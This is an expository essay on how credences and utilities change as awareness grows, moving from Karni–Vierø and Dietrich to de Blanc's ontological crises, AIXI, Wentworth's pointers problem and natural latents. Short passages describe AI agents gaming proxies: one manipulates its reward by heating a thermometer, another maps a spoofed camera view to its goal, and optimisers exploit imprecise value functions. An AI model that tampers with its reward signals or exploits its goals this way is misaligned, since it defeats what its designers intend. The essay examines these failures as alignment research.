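If Q(S) × V_S equals P(S) × U in every state S, an agent with credences Q and utilities V makes the same choices as one with credences P and utilities U. Choices determine only the product of credence and utility in each state. Adding a fixed bonus for being well to every outcome in the "cured" state also leaves choices unchanged, because every ticket's expected utility rises by the same amount.

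An intermediate result in Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* makes the same point more generally. Before they assume monotonicity, their axioms yield only a score for each outcome in each state, and the agent ranks acts by adding up the scores. Monotonicity allows them to split each score into a credence and a utility that is the same in all states, but it doesn't require that split. The second patient also satisfies monotonicity, since dividing every utility in a state by three doesn't change the order of gambles in that state. Karni and Vierø prove that the credences are unique, but this holds only if we assume that outcomes are worth the same in every state.

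The problem is starkest when an agent does not care what happens in some state. Karni and Vierø call a state *null*, meaning that the agent considers it impossible, if changing what an act yields there never affects the agent's preferences. Suppose a patient has no heirs and doesn't care what happens to their money after death. The patient is then indifferent to what a ticket pays if the treatment kills them, so this definition implies that they are certain the treatment won't kill them.

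### Which outcomes count as constant?

An economist must specify what the outcomes are before saying that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Suppose a trader will be paid tomorrow, when a euro will be worth either three dollars or one dollar. The trader considers the two exchange rates equally likely and ranks contracts by their expected value in dollars. A contract that pays one euro if the rate is three pays three dollars in that state, so its expected value is $1.50, while a contract that pays one euro if the rate is one has an expected value of $0.50.

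An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the trader at both exchange rates will infer credences of 0.5 and 0.5. The trader values a euro paid at the first rate three times as much as a euro paid at the second, so an economist who assumes that a euro is worth the same at both rates will infer credences of 0.75 and 0.25. Both economists use a utility function that doesn't vary with the exchange rate, and both predict all the trader's choices correctly. They disagree about which currency is worth the same to the trader at both rates, and the trader's choices between contracts can't settle that.

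Savage met a version of this difficulty with small worlds. A small world is the simplified set of states and outcomes used for a particular decision, whereas the grand world leaves out nothing that matters. He found that two small-world descriptions that seemed equivalent could lead to different pairs of credences and utilities, and he attributed this to the way small worlds are built. The currency example suggests a more specific explanation. "Ten euros" looks like a single outcome in a small world that ignores exchange rates, but in a larger world it is an act whose value depends on the rate. The two descriptions treat different acts as constant.

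Awareness growth makes this worse, because an agent can discover that an outcome it took to be constant was not. Karni and Vierø apply their theory to small worlds in which a person listing outcomes for one decision forgets one they know about. Dietrich compares his agent's limited picture of the world to a small world, except that the agent's picture can change. The patient treated "cured" as a single outcome until they thought of the side effect. Suppose the patient now splits the old credence of 0.5 in a cure into 0.3 without damage and 0.2 with it, and gives a cure with damage a utility of 4. The new treatment is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.6.

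An observer who still treats "cured" as one outcome worth 10 will conclude that the patient's credence in a cure has fallen to 0.38, since 0.38 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 is also 5.6. An observer who instead holds the credence at 0.5 will conclude that the utility of "cured" has fallen to 7.6. But the patient is as confident as before of getting rid of the illness, and likes a cure without damage just as much.

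### What a changed bet shows

Anyone who accepts only choices as evidence must assume something about a person's values to learn anything about their beliefs. Suppose a patient is at first indifferent between £10 if cured and £10 if not cured. Then it occurs to the patient that a cure would mean many more years to pay for, and they become indifferent between £10 if cured and £20 if not cured. This could mean that money is worth the same to them as before in each state and the ratio of their credence in being cured to their credence in not being cured has doubled, or that their credences are unchanged and money in the cured state has become twice as valuable relative to money in the other.

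So economists can use bets to test reverse Bayesianism only jointly with the assumption that values have stayed the same. A patient whose bets obey the rule might have changed both credences and utilities in ways that cancel out.

This is a good reason for an economist to keep utilities fixed, but Karni and Vierø gave a different one for their axiom. In the abstract of a March 2012 draft, they called the axiom that links levels of awareness "act independence" and motivated it by the idea that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs do not change. By September, they had changed the linking axiom in the abstract to invariant risk preferences and no longer mentioned basic needs there.

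The appeal to needs is plausible for outcomes like hunger or pain, but less convincing for "cured", which matters to the patient partly because of what it usually brings, such as being able to work and walk. When the patient learns that a cure might not bring these things, their needs can stay the same while the value of "cured" falls. An economist could keep the axiom by describing outcomes in terms of needs, so that the patient changes only their belief about whether a cure will meet them. But this requires describing outcomes in full, as Savage proposed, and an agent that is unaware of something relevant can't do that.

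Karni and Vierø are explicitly committed to using choices as evidence. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, they require that every bet in the model be one that people could settle once the facts are in. Dietrich rejects this outlook. He calls his position "mentalistic rather than behaviouristic" and holds that an agent's preferences should be over things the agent can conceive. On his view, we can learn an agent's concepts from the agent's own reports, common sense or evidence about the brain, as well as from observed choices. He adds that Savage was concerned with rationality from the agent's own perspective, whereas mainstream economists prefer to treat the states and outcomes as the economist's hypothesis about the agent.

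A mentalist can say that there is a fact about whether the patient's confidence or valuation has changed, even when no bet reveals it, and can ask the patient which it was. The answer may be unreliable, but it is evidence. This helps explain why Dietrich, the one who doesn't restrict himself to choices, has a theorem that lets utilities change as well as credences. His mentalism doesn't by itself show that utilities do change, but it removes one motive for assuming that they don't.

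In many applications, keeping utilities fixed is harmless. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper 2025) studies a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs a contractor might have, as when a government orders a novel weapon system. The contractor can tell the buyer about further possible costs before she offers a menu of contracts. She then revises her beliefs by reverse Bayesianism, except that she also rules out any costs that a contractor would have had no incentive to reveal. If she had overlooked only higher costs, contractors with those costs will tell her, since otherwise none of the contracts would suit them. If she had overlooked only lower costs, no contractor will tell her, because the news would make them all look expensive. Learning about costs gives the buyer no reason to want the weapon more or less, so fixing her payoffs isolates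 the effect of her new beliefs.

### A utility for the unknown

Karni and Vierø made one exception to the rule that only credences need attention. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the agent suspects that its list of outcomes is incomplete and also has a utility for "none of the above".

| | New: success | New: failure | New: none of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Established: success** | s1 | s3 | s7 |
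| **Established: failure** | s2 | s4 | s8 |
| **Established: none of the above** | s5 | s6 | s9 |

The patient can describe s1 to s4 completely. In the other five states, at least one medication has an effect that the patient can't describe in advance.

We normally measure the utility of an outcome by comparing getting it for certain with gambles over other outcomes. To do this for "none of the above", we would need an act that yields it in all nine states, and a standard model with this outcome added to its list would contain one. Karni and Vierø exclude this act because nobody could deliver a new outcome in every state. If s1 occurs, both medications have succeeded and there is no new outcome to deliver. They find it far-fetched to suppose that an agent has preferences about such an offer. In s5 to s9, a new outcome does exist, and one can promise in advance to deliver whatever it turns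 out to be. Their model therefore includes acts that yield the unknown outcome in those five states, but every act yields a known outcome in s1 to s4.

This is enough to measure the utility of the unknown. Suppose two acts have the same results in s1 to s4. In s5 to s9, one yields failure and the other gives an even chance of success or the unknown. If failure has utility 0 and success has utility 1, a patient who is indifferent between the acts gives the unknown a utility of −1. A further axiom, *separability*, ensures that this answer is the same whatever results the acts share in s1 to s4.

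Karni and Vierø interpret this number as an emotion. Of two people on the same scale, the one with the higher utility for the unknown is more excited about it, or less afraid of it. To see how this can decide a choice, suppose the patient is sure that the established medication has no surprises left, so that s5, s6 and s9 have a credence of zero. The other credences, which are invented here, are 0.5 for s1, 0.2 for s2, 0.1 each for s3 and s4, 0.07 for s7 and 0.03 for s8. If *u* is the utility of the unknown, the expected utilities are

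established: 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.07 = 0.67

new: 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 × *u* = 0.7 + 0.1 × *u*

The patient should take the new medication if *u* is above −0.3. If *u* is −1, the new medication scores 0.6, so a fearful patient will take the established one. A patient with the same credences but a *u* of 0.5 will take the new one. In Karni and Vierø's earlier model, which has only s1 to s4, both patients would choose the new medication because s2 is more likely than s3.

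The fearful patient might also prefer a bet that the new medication will succeed to a bet that the established one will, and yet take the established one. Karni and Vierø suggest that an observer could infer from this pattern that the patient is aware of their own unawareness. If the patient believed that s1 to s4 were the only possibilities, betting on a medication would amount to the same thing as taking it. People can settle a bet on whether anything unforeseen will turn up, so an observer can also offer one to separate the patient's fear from the probability of a surprise. But the observer must again assume that the payoff is worth the same to the patient whether or not something unforeseen turns up.

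Even here, the utilities of known outcomes stay fixed, because Karni and Vierø assume that discovering the unknown effect doesn't change the patient's risk preferences over the outcomes already on the list. They let the credence in further surprises rise or fall, since some discoveries fill a gap while others, like the discovery of DNA's structure, raise new questions. Their theorem about discoveries leaves out the utility of the unknown, so it doesn't determine whether a patient who has had one bad surprise should fear the next one more.

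Vierø has since relaxed the treatment of values in two ways. In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) objects that a single number can't represent someone who expects good surprises from one act and bad surprises from another. For example, researchers testing sildenafil for another condition noticed the side effect that made it famous as Viagra, whereas some people feared unknown harms from COVID-19 vaccines. An observer who assumed that such a person had only one utility for the unknown could wrongly judge them irrational. In Vierø's model, the agent can have several unknowns in mind, such as "something good" and "something terrible". With one good and one bad unknown, a choice between vaccination and no vaccination has sixteen states for the agent but only nine for an observer. People can't bet on the difference, because nobody can verify how a person expected to feel about a surprise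 or how they feel about it afterwards.

The other change concerns agents who plan over many periods. In Vierø (2021), *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, the agent knows that her utility function may change as her awareness grows. She doesn't yet have the new function, so she plans with a forecast of it based on what she is aware of now. If she later discovers something new, she may abandon her plan but still think it was right given her earlier awareness. When Vierø applies the model to investors, asset prices fluctuate more than they would if awareness never grew, because each discovery changes what investors expect and how they trade off present against future consumption.

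## What happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world is replaced?

The patient who thinks of a lasting side effect still knows what "relieved" and "uncured" mean, so the old utilities still apply to something. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered agents in an ontological crisis, whose old utilities no longer apply to anything. Such an agent starts with a model of the world, or ontology, that its programmers understand. They write its goal as a utility function over the states in that ontology, but the agent later adopts a better ontology. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem.

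De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not refer to them at all. Later alignment accounts such as *Ontology identification* use the example of a machine that makes diamonds, which has the same problem if its programmers define a diamond as an arrangement of atoms.

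In philosophy of science, a bridge law links a term in one theory to a term in another, as when physicists relate the old description of temperature to the new one. Pärnpuu points out that an agent with a suitable bridge law could carry its goal over to its new model fairly easily. De Blanc wanted a procedure for agents that don't have one. Programmers cannot always supply the bridge law, because they may not understand an ontology that the agent has learned from experience. Pärnpuu imagines a program for analysing gene sequences that discovers parts of genes more fundamental than any its programmers knew about.

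### Goals about percepts

An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal concerns only its own inputs. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes, so its goal remains well defined. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way. At each step it receives an observation and a numerical reward. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit its past inputs and acts to maximise its expected total reward.

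De Blanc accepts that defining the goal by a reward signal avoids the problem, but rejects the approach. The people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. An agent that cares only about the signal may try to manipulate the system that produces it. If the temperature agent's goal were a certain reading on a thermometer, the agent could succeed by holding a match under the thermometer while the room stayed cold. De Blanc therefore wants the utility function to refer to states of the world, so someone has to work out how to translate it when the agent's model is replaced.

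### Two models and a map between them

He restricts himself to *finite state models*, which have a finite list of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step the agent sends out a motor symbol, such as "move left", and the model enters a new hidden state that depends on the motor symbol and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor symbol that depends only on the new state. Either step may involve chance. A table T of transition probabilities for each motor symbol and a table A of the probabilities of each sensor symbol in each state describe the model completely. The agent assigns utilities to the hidden states, which therefore play the role that outcomes played in Savage's scheme.

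The old and new models must use the same motor and sensor symbols, which de Blanc treats as fixed by the agent's body. These symbols are all that the two models are certain to share. Suppose a robot replaces its model of a corridor. "Move left" and "I see the right-hand wall" mean the same before and after, so the robot can match each end of the corridor in the old model to the correct end in the new one. If the symbols could change meaning too, a translation that swapped the two ends would fit just as well.

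The translation map, which de Blanc calls φ, runs from the new states to the old ones. This may seem backwards, but the agent has utilities only for old states, so to evaluate a new state it must first ask which old state or states it resembles. The map gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones, and the utility of a new state *s* is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

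U⁺(*s*) = sum over old states *o* of φ(*o* given *s*) × U(*o*)

If the map treats a new state as a mixture of two old states, with a weight of 0.7 on one whose utility is 10 and 0.3 on one whose utility is 0, the new state has a utility of 7.

De Blanc places three requirements on φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for those names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a pairing. He considers the last requirement the useful one, since an agent has no reason to switch to a model isomorphic to its old one. He expects it to apply because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. That is plausible when a robot has miscounted the locations in a corridor, but much less obvious for atoms and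 quantum states, where the difficulty is that the two models look so different.

### What the search minimises

To turn these requirements into a calculation, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) He then looks for the pair of maps that lets each model imitate the other as well as possible, an idea he takes from bisimulation in computer science.

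The new model directly predicts the result of taking an action in one of its states. The agent can also translate that state into the old model with φ, use the old model to predict the action's result, and translate that result back with ψ. The closer this indirect prediction is to the direct one, the better the maps φ and ψ are. De Blanc also runs this test in the other direction, using the new model to imitate the old one, and compares the two models' predictions about what the agent will sense.

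He measures the gap between two predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p* is the model's own probability distribution and *q* is the translated one, the divergence is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the possible results. When the model is certain what will happen, this reduces to −log of the probability that the translated prediction gives to that result. The penalty is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is a half, and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Writing D for the total divergence over all the starting states, the maps should minimise

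Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and *x* ranges over the actions. The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply. The version above follows de Blanc's description in words.

jimrandomh (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, opened a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure. The commenter objected that the divergence of *p* from *q* generally differs from that of *q* from *p*, and wondered whether an agent using it would behave erratically as it moved between ontologies. The total is less lopsided than this suggests, because swapping the old and new models, along with φ and ψ, leaves it unchanged. But the paper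 gives no argument that this measure is better than the alternatives, and a different one could produce a different map and so a different goal.

### A corridor with one more place than expected

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while all other locations have 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc thinks the agent should still go to the right end. He can just about imagine it stopping one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer seems wrong to him.

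He ran a simple hill-climbing program ten times from random starting values and kept the best maps. In these maps, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new third location is split almost evenly between the old second, with a probability of 0.503, and the old third, with 0.496. The table gives the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal and for two goals that he doesn't consider.

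| New location | Old location it maps to | Goal: right end | Goal: third location | Goal: one point per step to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 1.495 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The goal of standing at the right end translates cleanly, as de Blanc hoped. An agent that wanted to stand at the third location will now go to the fourth, and will regard the new third location as only about half as good. Whether that is right depends on why the third location mattered. The agent should go to the new fourth location if the old third mattered because it was next to the right-hand wall, but to the new third if the programmers chose it because a power socket is two steps from the left-hand wall. In the old corridor both descriptions picked out the same place, so nobody had to choose between them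 when writing the utility function. The map sends the agent to the fourth location in either case, because it doesn't take the reason into account.

The last column shows a less obvious change. In the old corridor, every step to the right was worth one point. In the new one, the steps at either end are still worth one point each, but the two in the middle are worth about half a point each. The agent used to be indifferent between staying where it was and an even chance of moving one step left or right, unless it was at an end. Now, at the fourth location, staying has a utility of 2 and that gamble is worth about 2.25, so the agent will take the gamble. It ranks the locations in the order its programmers would want, but its attitude to risk has changed because of where the map happened to put the extra location.

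Predictions are inaccurate in the middle of the corridor because the old model has four locations and the new one has five. Suppose the agent is at the new third location and moves right, which will certainly take it to the fourth. To predict this with the old model, the agent translates its position into a roughly even mixture of the old second and third locations. Moving right turns this into a mixture of the old third and fourth. Translating back gives a probability of about 0.14 to the new third location, 0.36 to the fourth and 0.50 to the fifth. So even the best maps the program found give the correct location only about a third of the probability, for a penalty of about 1.02.

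De Blanc says that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is true at the ends of the corridor and roughly true for the old second and third locations, which return to themselves with probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.86. But the new third location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28 and is more likely to come back as the second or the fourth.

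### Only predictions determine the map

The search minimises a quantity that doesn't include the utility function, so a robot that wants to be at the left end and one that wants to be at the right end will compute the same map if they have the same two models. The agent's old and new beliefs about how the world works determine the map, and its values come in only at the end, when it averages the old utilities.

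One consequence is that the search gives no extra weight to the distinctions that matter to the goal. A map that confuses two old states incurs the same penalty whether the agent is indifferent between them or considers one of them a disaster. The corridor map is vague about the middle, which doesn't matter if the agent's goal is at the end but matters a great deal if it is at the third location.

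Another consequence is that the trouble with percepts partly returns. Suppose the corridor does have four locations, but the robot's new model includes a fifth state, in which someone has put a screen in front of its camera showing the view from the right end. In this state, moving right changes nothing and moving left takes the robot to the third location, just as at the real end. The predictions about what the robot will sense and where it can go next therefore favour mapping the fifth state to the old right end, which gives it a utility of 1. This happens even though the robot's goal is about its location rather than what it sees, and its new model distinguishes the screen from the wall, because the map compares states by what they lead the robot to sense and do. If some action revealed the difference, the map could treat the two states differently, but the reason would still have nothing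 to do with what the programmers wanted.

### No new state can be worse than the worst old one

An average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers that go into it. Since the translated utility of a new state is an average of old utilities,

lowest old utility ≤ U⁺(*s*) ≤ highest old utility

for every new state and every possible map. In effect, the agent treats each new state as a lottery over the old ones, much as the traveller in the first section placed Bangkok by comparing it with a gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The new third location is as good as a lottery ticket with about an even chance of the old second location and the old third. Nothing outside the old range can be as good as such a ticket, so the agent cannot regard a discovery as worse than everything it knew before, or better.

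Suppose the patient's new picture includes a cure with lasting damage, and they evaluate that outcome by translation. The old utilities were 10, 6 and 0, so the outcome's utility can't be below 0, the utility of staying ill. If the patient has a credence of 0.05 in this outcome and reduces the other credences in proportion, the new treatment's expected utility is at least 0.95 × 6.8 = 6.46. That beats the old treatment's 6, so the patient will take the new treatment, however bad the damage is. A patient free to give the outcome a utility of −20 would get an expected utility of 5.46 and refuse, as they would at any utility below −9.2.

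Changing the scale doesn't help, because an affine transformation of the old utilities transforms the translated ones in the same way, and the damage would still be ranked no worse than staying ill. The method does at least give an answer when no old outcome survives. Dietrich proves that the utilities of unaffected outcomes change only by an affine transformation, but that rule applies to nothing in this case.

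The programmers might try to allow for very bad outcomes by including a catastrophe in the old ontology, with a utility of −1,000. This works only if the map connects new harms to that state. The map is based on predictions, so a new disaster that looked and behaved quite unlike the old catastrophe would get little or none of the −1,000.

The limit may matter even when the agent merely redescribes the world it already knew. If the old states covered everything, each new state is part of an old one, so a defender of the method could say that nothing new remains to be evaluated. But the old utility may have been an overall rating of outcomes that differ in value. A patient who gave "cured" a utility of 10 while vaguely assuming that some cures are better than others should be able to rate the best cures above 10 once they can tell them apart. The defence doesn't apply at all when a new ontology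 adds possibilities that the old one left out, as an expansion does.

### What de Blanc left open

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point. It covers only finite state models, and he says it isn't computationally tractable for large ones. He leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths, replaced sensors or motors, and large structured ontologies for others to work on. An agent that switches from a model based on atoms to one based on quantum physics needs at least some of these extensions, so the method can't yet handle the paper's opening example.

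The hill-climbing program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves but that may be worse than others. De Blanc ran it ten times to deal with this. Local optima are a minor problem in a four-location corridor, but the map determines what the agent will pursue. Two copies of an agent with the same evidence could start the search from different random values, settle on different maps and end up with different goals.

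Repeated changes of ontology raise a further problem, because each translation averages again. Suppose an agent that wants to stand at the third of four locations comes to believe there are five, translates its goal, and then goes back to believing there are four. If it translates the new goal back with de Blanc's maps, the third location has a utility of about 0.86 and the second has 0.13. De Blanc's proposal for practical use avoids this. The programmers would write the utility function for one ontology, and before the agent was switched on, a program would translate it into every other ontology the agent might adopt, so that each translation started from the original. The programmers would have to specify this family of ontologies in advance. An agent that went outside the family would need to keep a copy of the first ontology and translate from that.

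Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought it was premature to look for an algorithm, since choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc names some of these himself. His setup separates the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in, and he suggests merging the two. The agent would then have a single large model in which only some states have utilities, and it would have to generalise from those to the rest. This would make an ontological crisis more like the patient's problem, where some outcomes already have utilities and a new outcome needs one.

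He also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their values when their ontologies change. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith and with it the model of the world her goals were based on. She may decide that helping the poor is still worthwhile, justifying it by the common good instead of the Bible, and let other goals go. Her new beliefs don't determine which goals she keeps, so she has to ask which ones she still finds desirable. De Blanc's procedure has no step where an agent could ask this.

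## Is the loss of a goal's meaning a problem about values or about beliefs?

De Blanc's procedure needs such a step if the agent loses something it valued in an ontological crisis, but not if the agent only has to find the same thing in a new model. Writers on alignment describe ontological crises in both ways, sometimes on the same website. LessWrong's wiki entry on *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to reconstruct their preferences. But LessWrong's definition of ontology identification requires an agent to keep optimising "the same external facts" while its representation of them changes.

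On what I'll call the revaluation view, the goal no longer refers to anything, so the agent must decide again what to value. On the translation view, the agent's values are intact, and it has to identify, in its new model, the thing the old term referred to. De Blanc wrote only that the old goal may not be well-defined in the new ontology, which fits either view.

If the translation view is right, the problem is mainly about beliefs. An agent that looks for diamonds in the wrong part of its model of physics has made a factual mistake that more science would correct, whereas the former believer could not learn what to live for from more science.

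### Finding the old variable in the new model

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks how to score an agent by how much diamond it creates, counted as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agents he considers, like AIXI, model the world as a computer program that predicts their inputs. Nothing in such a program labels which parts represent atoms. Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases.

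This is the translation view, although Soares reaches it partly by setting the alternative aside. He stipulates a simple goal to avoid what he calls problems of philosophy. Similarly, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky chose diamond as the goal in *Diamond maximizer* (2015) because it is physically clear what counts as diamond.

In *Ontology identification*, Yudkowsky describes what might happen if nobody translates the goal. He imagines a version of AIXI that can conceive only of universes made of classical atoms, and whose utility function counts the diamonds in them. The agent then sees the results of quantum physics experiments. Its simplest explanation is that a vast computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. So the agent tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and it is not obvious what it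 would do.

We could also describe this agent as believing in quarks but giving the same utility to every universe made of them. Yudkowsky points out that an agent with zero credence in those universes would behave exactly like one that gives them all the same utility. As with the patient who had no heirs, an observer can't tell from the agent's choices alone whether the crisis has damaged its beliefs or its values.

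John Wentworth defends the translation view most explicitly, in his 2020 post *The Pointers Problem*. He starts from the idea that people value latent variables, the quantities in a model that we infer rather than observe. We see light and hear sounds, but we care about trees and other people's happiness. We also care about the real values of these variables rather than our estimates of them. Suppose an AI learns someone's preferences by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks a world low if its news photographs show mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that no photograph shows. The AI may conclude that the person prefers unreported genocides. To say that it has made a mistake, we need to know what "genocide" in the person's model refers to outside their head.

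Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. An AI that used the person's own model might predict badly, but the variables might not be defined in a better model. He says the conceptually difficult part is the "pointers", not the "values". He also admits that some pointers refer to nothing that exists, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are probably no ghosts.

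Wei Dai's position is harder to classify. In *ontological crisis in humans*, a 2012 post, he imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model that contains coins, furniture and pets. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because the new model doesn't supply the inputs its utility function needs. Dai thinks people avoid this by keeping their everyday model and consulting physics only when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles constitute pain. He doubts this will work in a future where people can merge or have countless copies of themselves.

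Dai hopes for a general algorithm that could translate an agent's goal from any ontology to any other. But he also takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation exists. Our everyday models are a hodgepodge produced by evolution, and they may not fit physics in any way we could accept. In that case, he says, feelings of nihilism would be legitimate.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which a variable in one model is certain to have a counterpart in another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. In an invented example, X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a broken stone, and Alice's latent variable is whether the stone is diamond or glass. She wants a guarantee that Bob could work this out from his own latent variable,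 whatever that variable is.

The proof uses two conditions. *Mediation* requires the latent variable to account for everything that connects the two parts. Once you know it, one half tells you nothing more about the other:

P(X₁ and X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Here Λ is the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both meet this condition, as one would hope of any good explanation. *Redundancy* requires that each part alone determines the latent variable, so Λ is a function of X₁ and also of X₂. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The kind of stone is a natural latent if each half shows whether the stone is diamond or glass, and the halves' other features, such as scratches, are unrelated.

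If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's must determine it. Given the value of Bob's variable, the two halves are independent, by mediation. But each half shows the kind of stone, and the two always agree. Independent halves can always agree only if there is just one kind the stone could be, so each value of Bob's variable goes with a single kind of stone.

Under the paper's assumptions, natural latents are also the only variables guaranteed to translate, though others may happen to. Bob is allowed to use a complete description of the left half as his latent variable, because once he knows everything about the left half, he learns nothing more about it from the right. He could use the right half in the same way. Alice's variable is therefore certain to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of each half, which is the redundancy condition.

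Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. Every sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far apart are otherwise nearly independent. So any model that explains why the chunks agree must determine the temperature, at least approximately, whether the model is about atoms or quantum fields. This is more than de Blanc could show for his agent that wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature. But it shows only that the agent's new model determines the temperature, not how the agent can find it there.

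### What natural latents give a theory of values

The paper does not discuss utilities, but there is an obvious way to apply it to them. Suppose an agent's old utilities depend only on a natural latent, and let *f* be the function that recovers this variable from the new model's latent variable *b*. Then the agent can set

U⁺(*b*) = U(*f*(*b*))

This gives each new state the utility of exactly one old state, whereas de Blanc's map could blend several. That blending changed the corridor robot's attitude to risk. There is also only one *f*, so two copies of the agent that found it must end up with the same goals.

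The guarantee depends on strong conditions. The old and new models must agree about the two chosen parts of the world, though they needn't agree about the rest. Because an agent usually changes its model to one that predicts better, this limits the method to goals about things the old model already predicted well. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. De Blanc also needed common ground, and used the agent's sensors and motors.

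Natural latents don't always exist, and many things that people value don't seem to be natural latents. Suppose someone treasures a ring because it was their grandmother's. Neither half of the ring shows who owned it, so Bob can explain everything the halves have in common without mentioning her. Choosing different parts, such as the ring and a family photograph, might help, but only if the photograph alone identifies the ring. Wentworth's examples of values include whether a smiling face is really a grimace. Happiness could still be a natural latent if separate parts of a person's brain each revealed it, but whether any do depends on facts about brains that the theorem doesn't cover.

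The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures how much uncertainty remains about Alice's variable once we know Bob's. In the paper's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether each batch's median is heads or tails. The two medians almost always match, so the median is nearly redundant. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

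This uncertainty seems small, but most of it comes from coins with a bias near one half. The median is close to a toss-up for these coins and nearly certain for almost all others. If a goal depended on the median, the translation would be excellent for most coins and close to useless for the borderline ones. An optimiser may seek out the borderline coins. A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* gives this as the reason pointers are hard. By Goodhart's law, an approximate value function is almost never good enough for an agent to optimise.

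### Translation between models since late 2025

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis on neural networks, suggests that translation depends on matching some items in advance. It concerns models that learn similar structures but store them in incompatible coordinates. For every conversion method in the thesis, somebody first has to recognise that an item in one model and an item in the other are about the same thing, as with a sentence and its translation into another language.

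*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) treats translation between two agents as a linear map. Concepts that the receiving agent can't represent lie in the map's null space, meaning the map sends them to zero. The paper illustrates this with a philosopher and an engineer, using a publicly available language model to turn sentences in each one's professional language into lists of 384 numbers. It predicts that the map will preserve the concepts they share with little loss but remove most of each one's jargon. Because the same language model encodes both sets of sentences, this is an easier test than translating between models that developed separately.

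Here, a goal stated in the engineer's jargon would give the philosopher's model nothing to pursue. Other recent work allows for such gaps from the start. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defines incommensurability as a map that acts on only part of an agent's set of states. The term is the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's, for the failure of rival scientific paradigms to map fully onto each other.

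*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) defines a partial translation between two mathematical communities as a pair of maps, and states that it has no general solution. Two communities might translate each other's accepted statements but not each other's examples or ways of investigating. Comparing their progress requires either a translation of their goals or an external standard of success. So a good translation of two communities' beliefs may not translate their goals.

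### Diamond turns out to be carbon

Suppose a collector values diamonds and then learns chemistry. In the new model, "diamond" could have meant either carbon or carbon atoms each bonded to four others. A collector who chose the first would value graphite too. This would be a mistake of fact, because the old concept distinguished hard, clear stones from soft, grey ones, and only the arrangement of the atoms does that. The translation view handles this case well because we can find the right variable by checking which one makes the same predictions as the old one, before asking what the collector now cares about.

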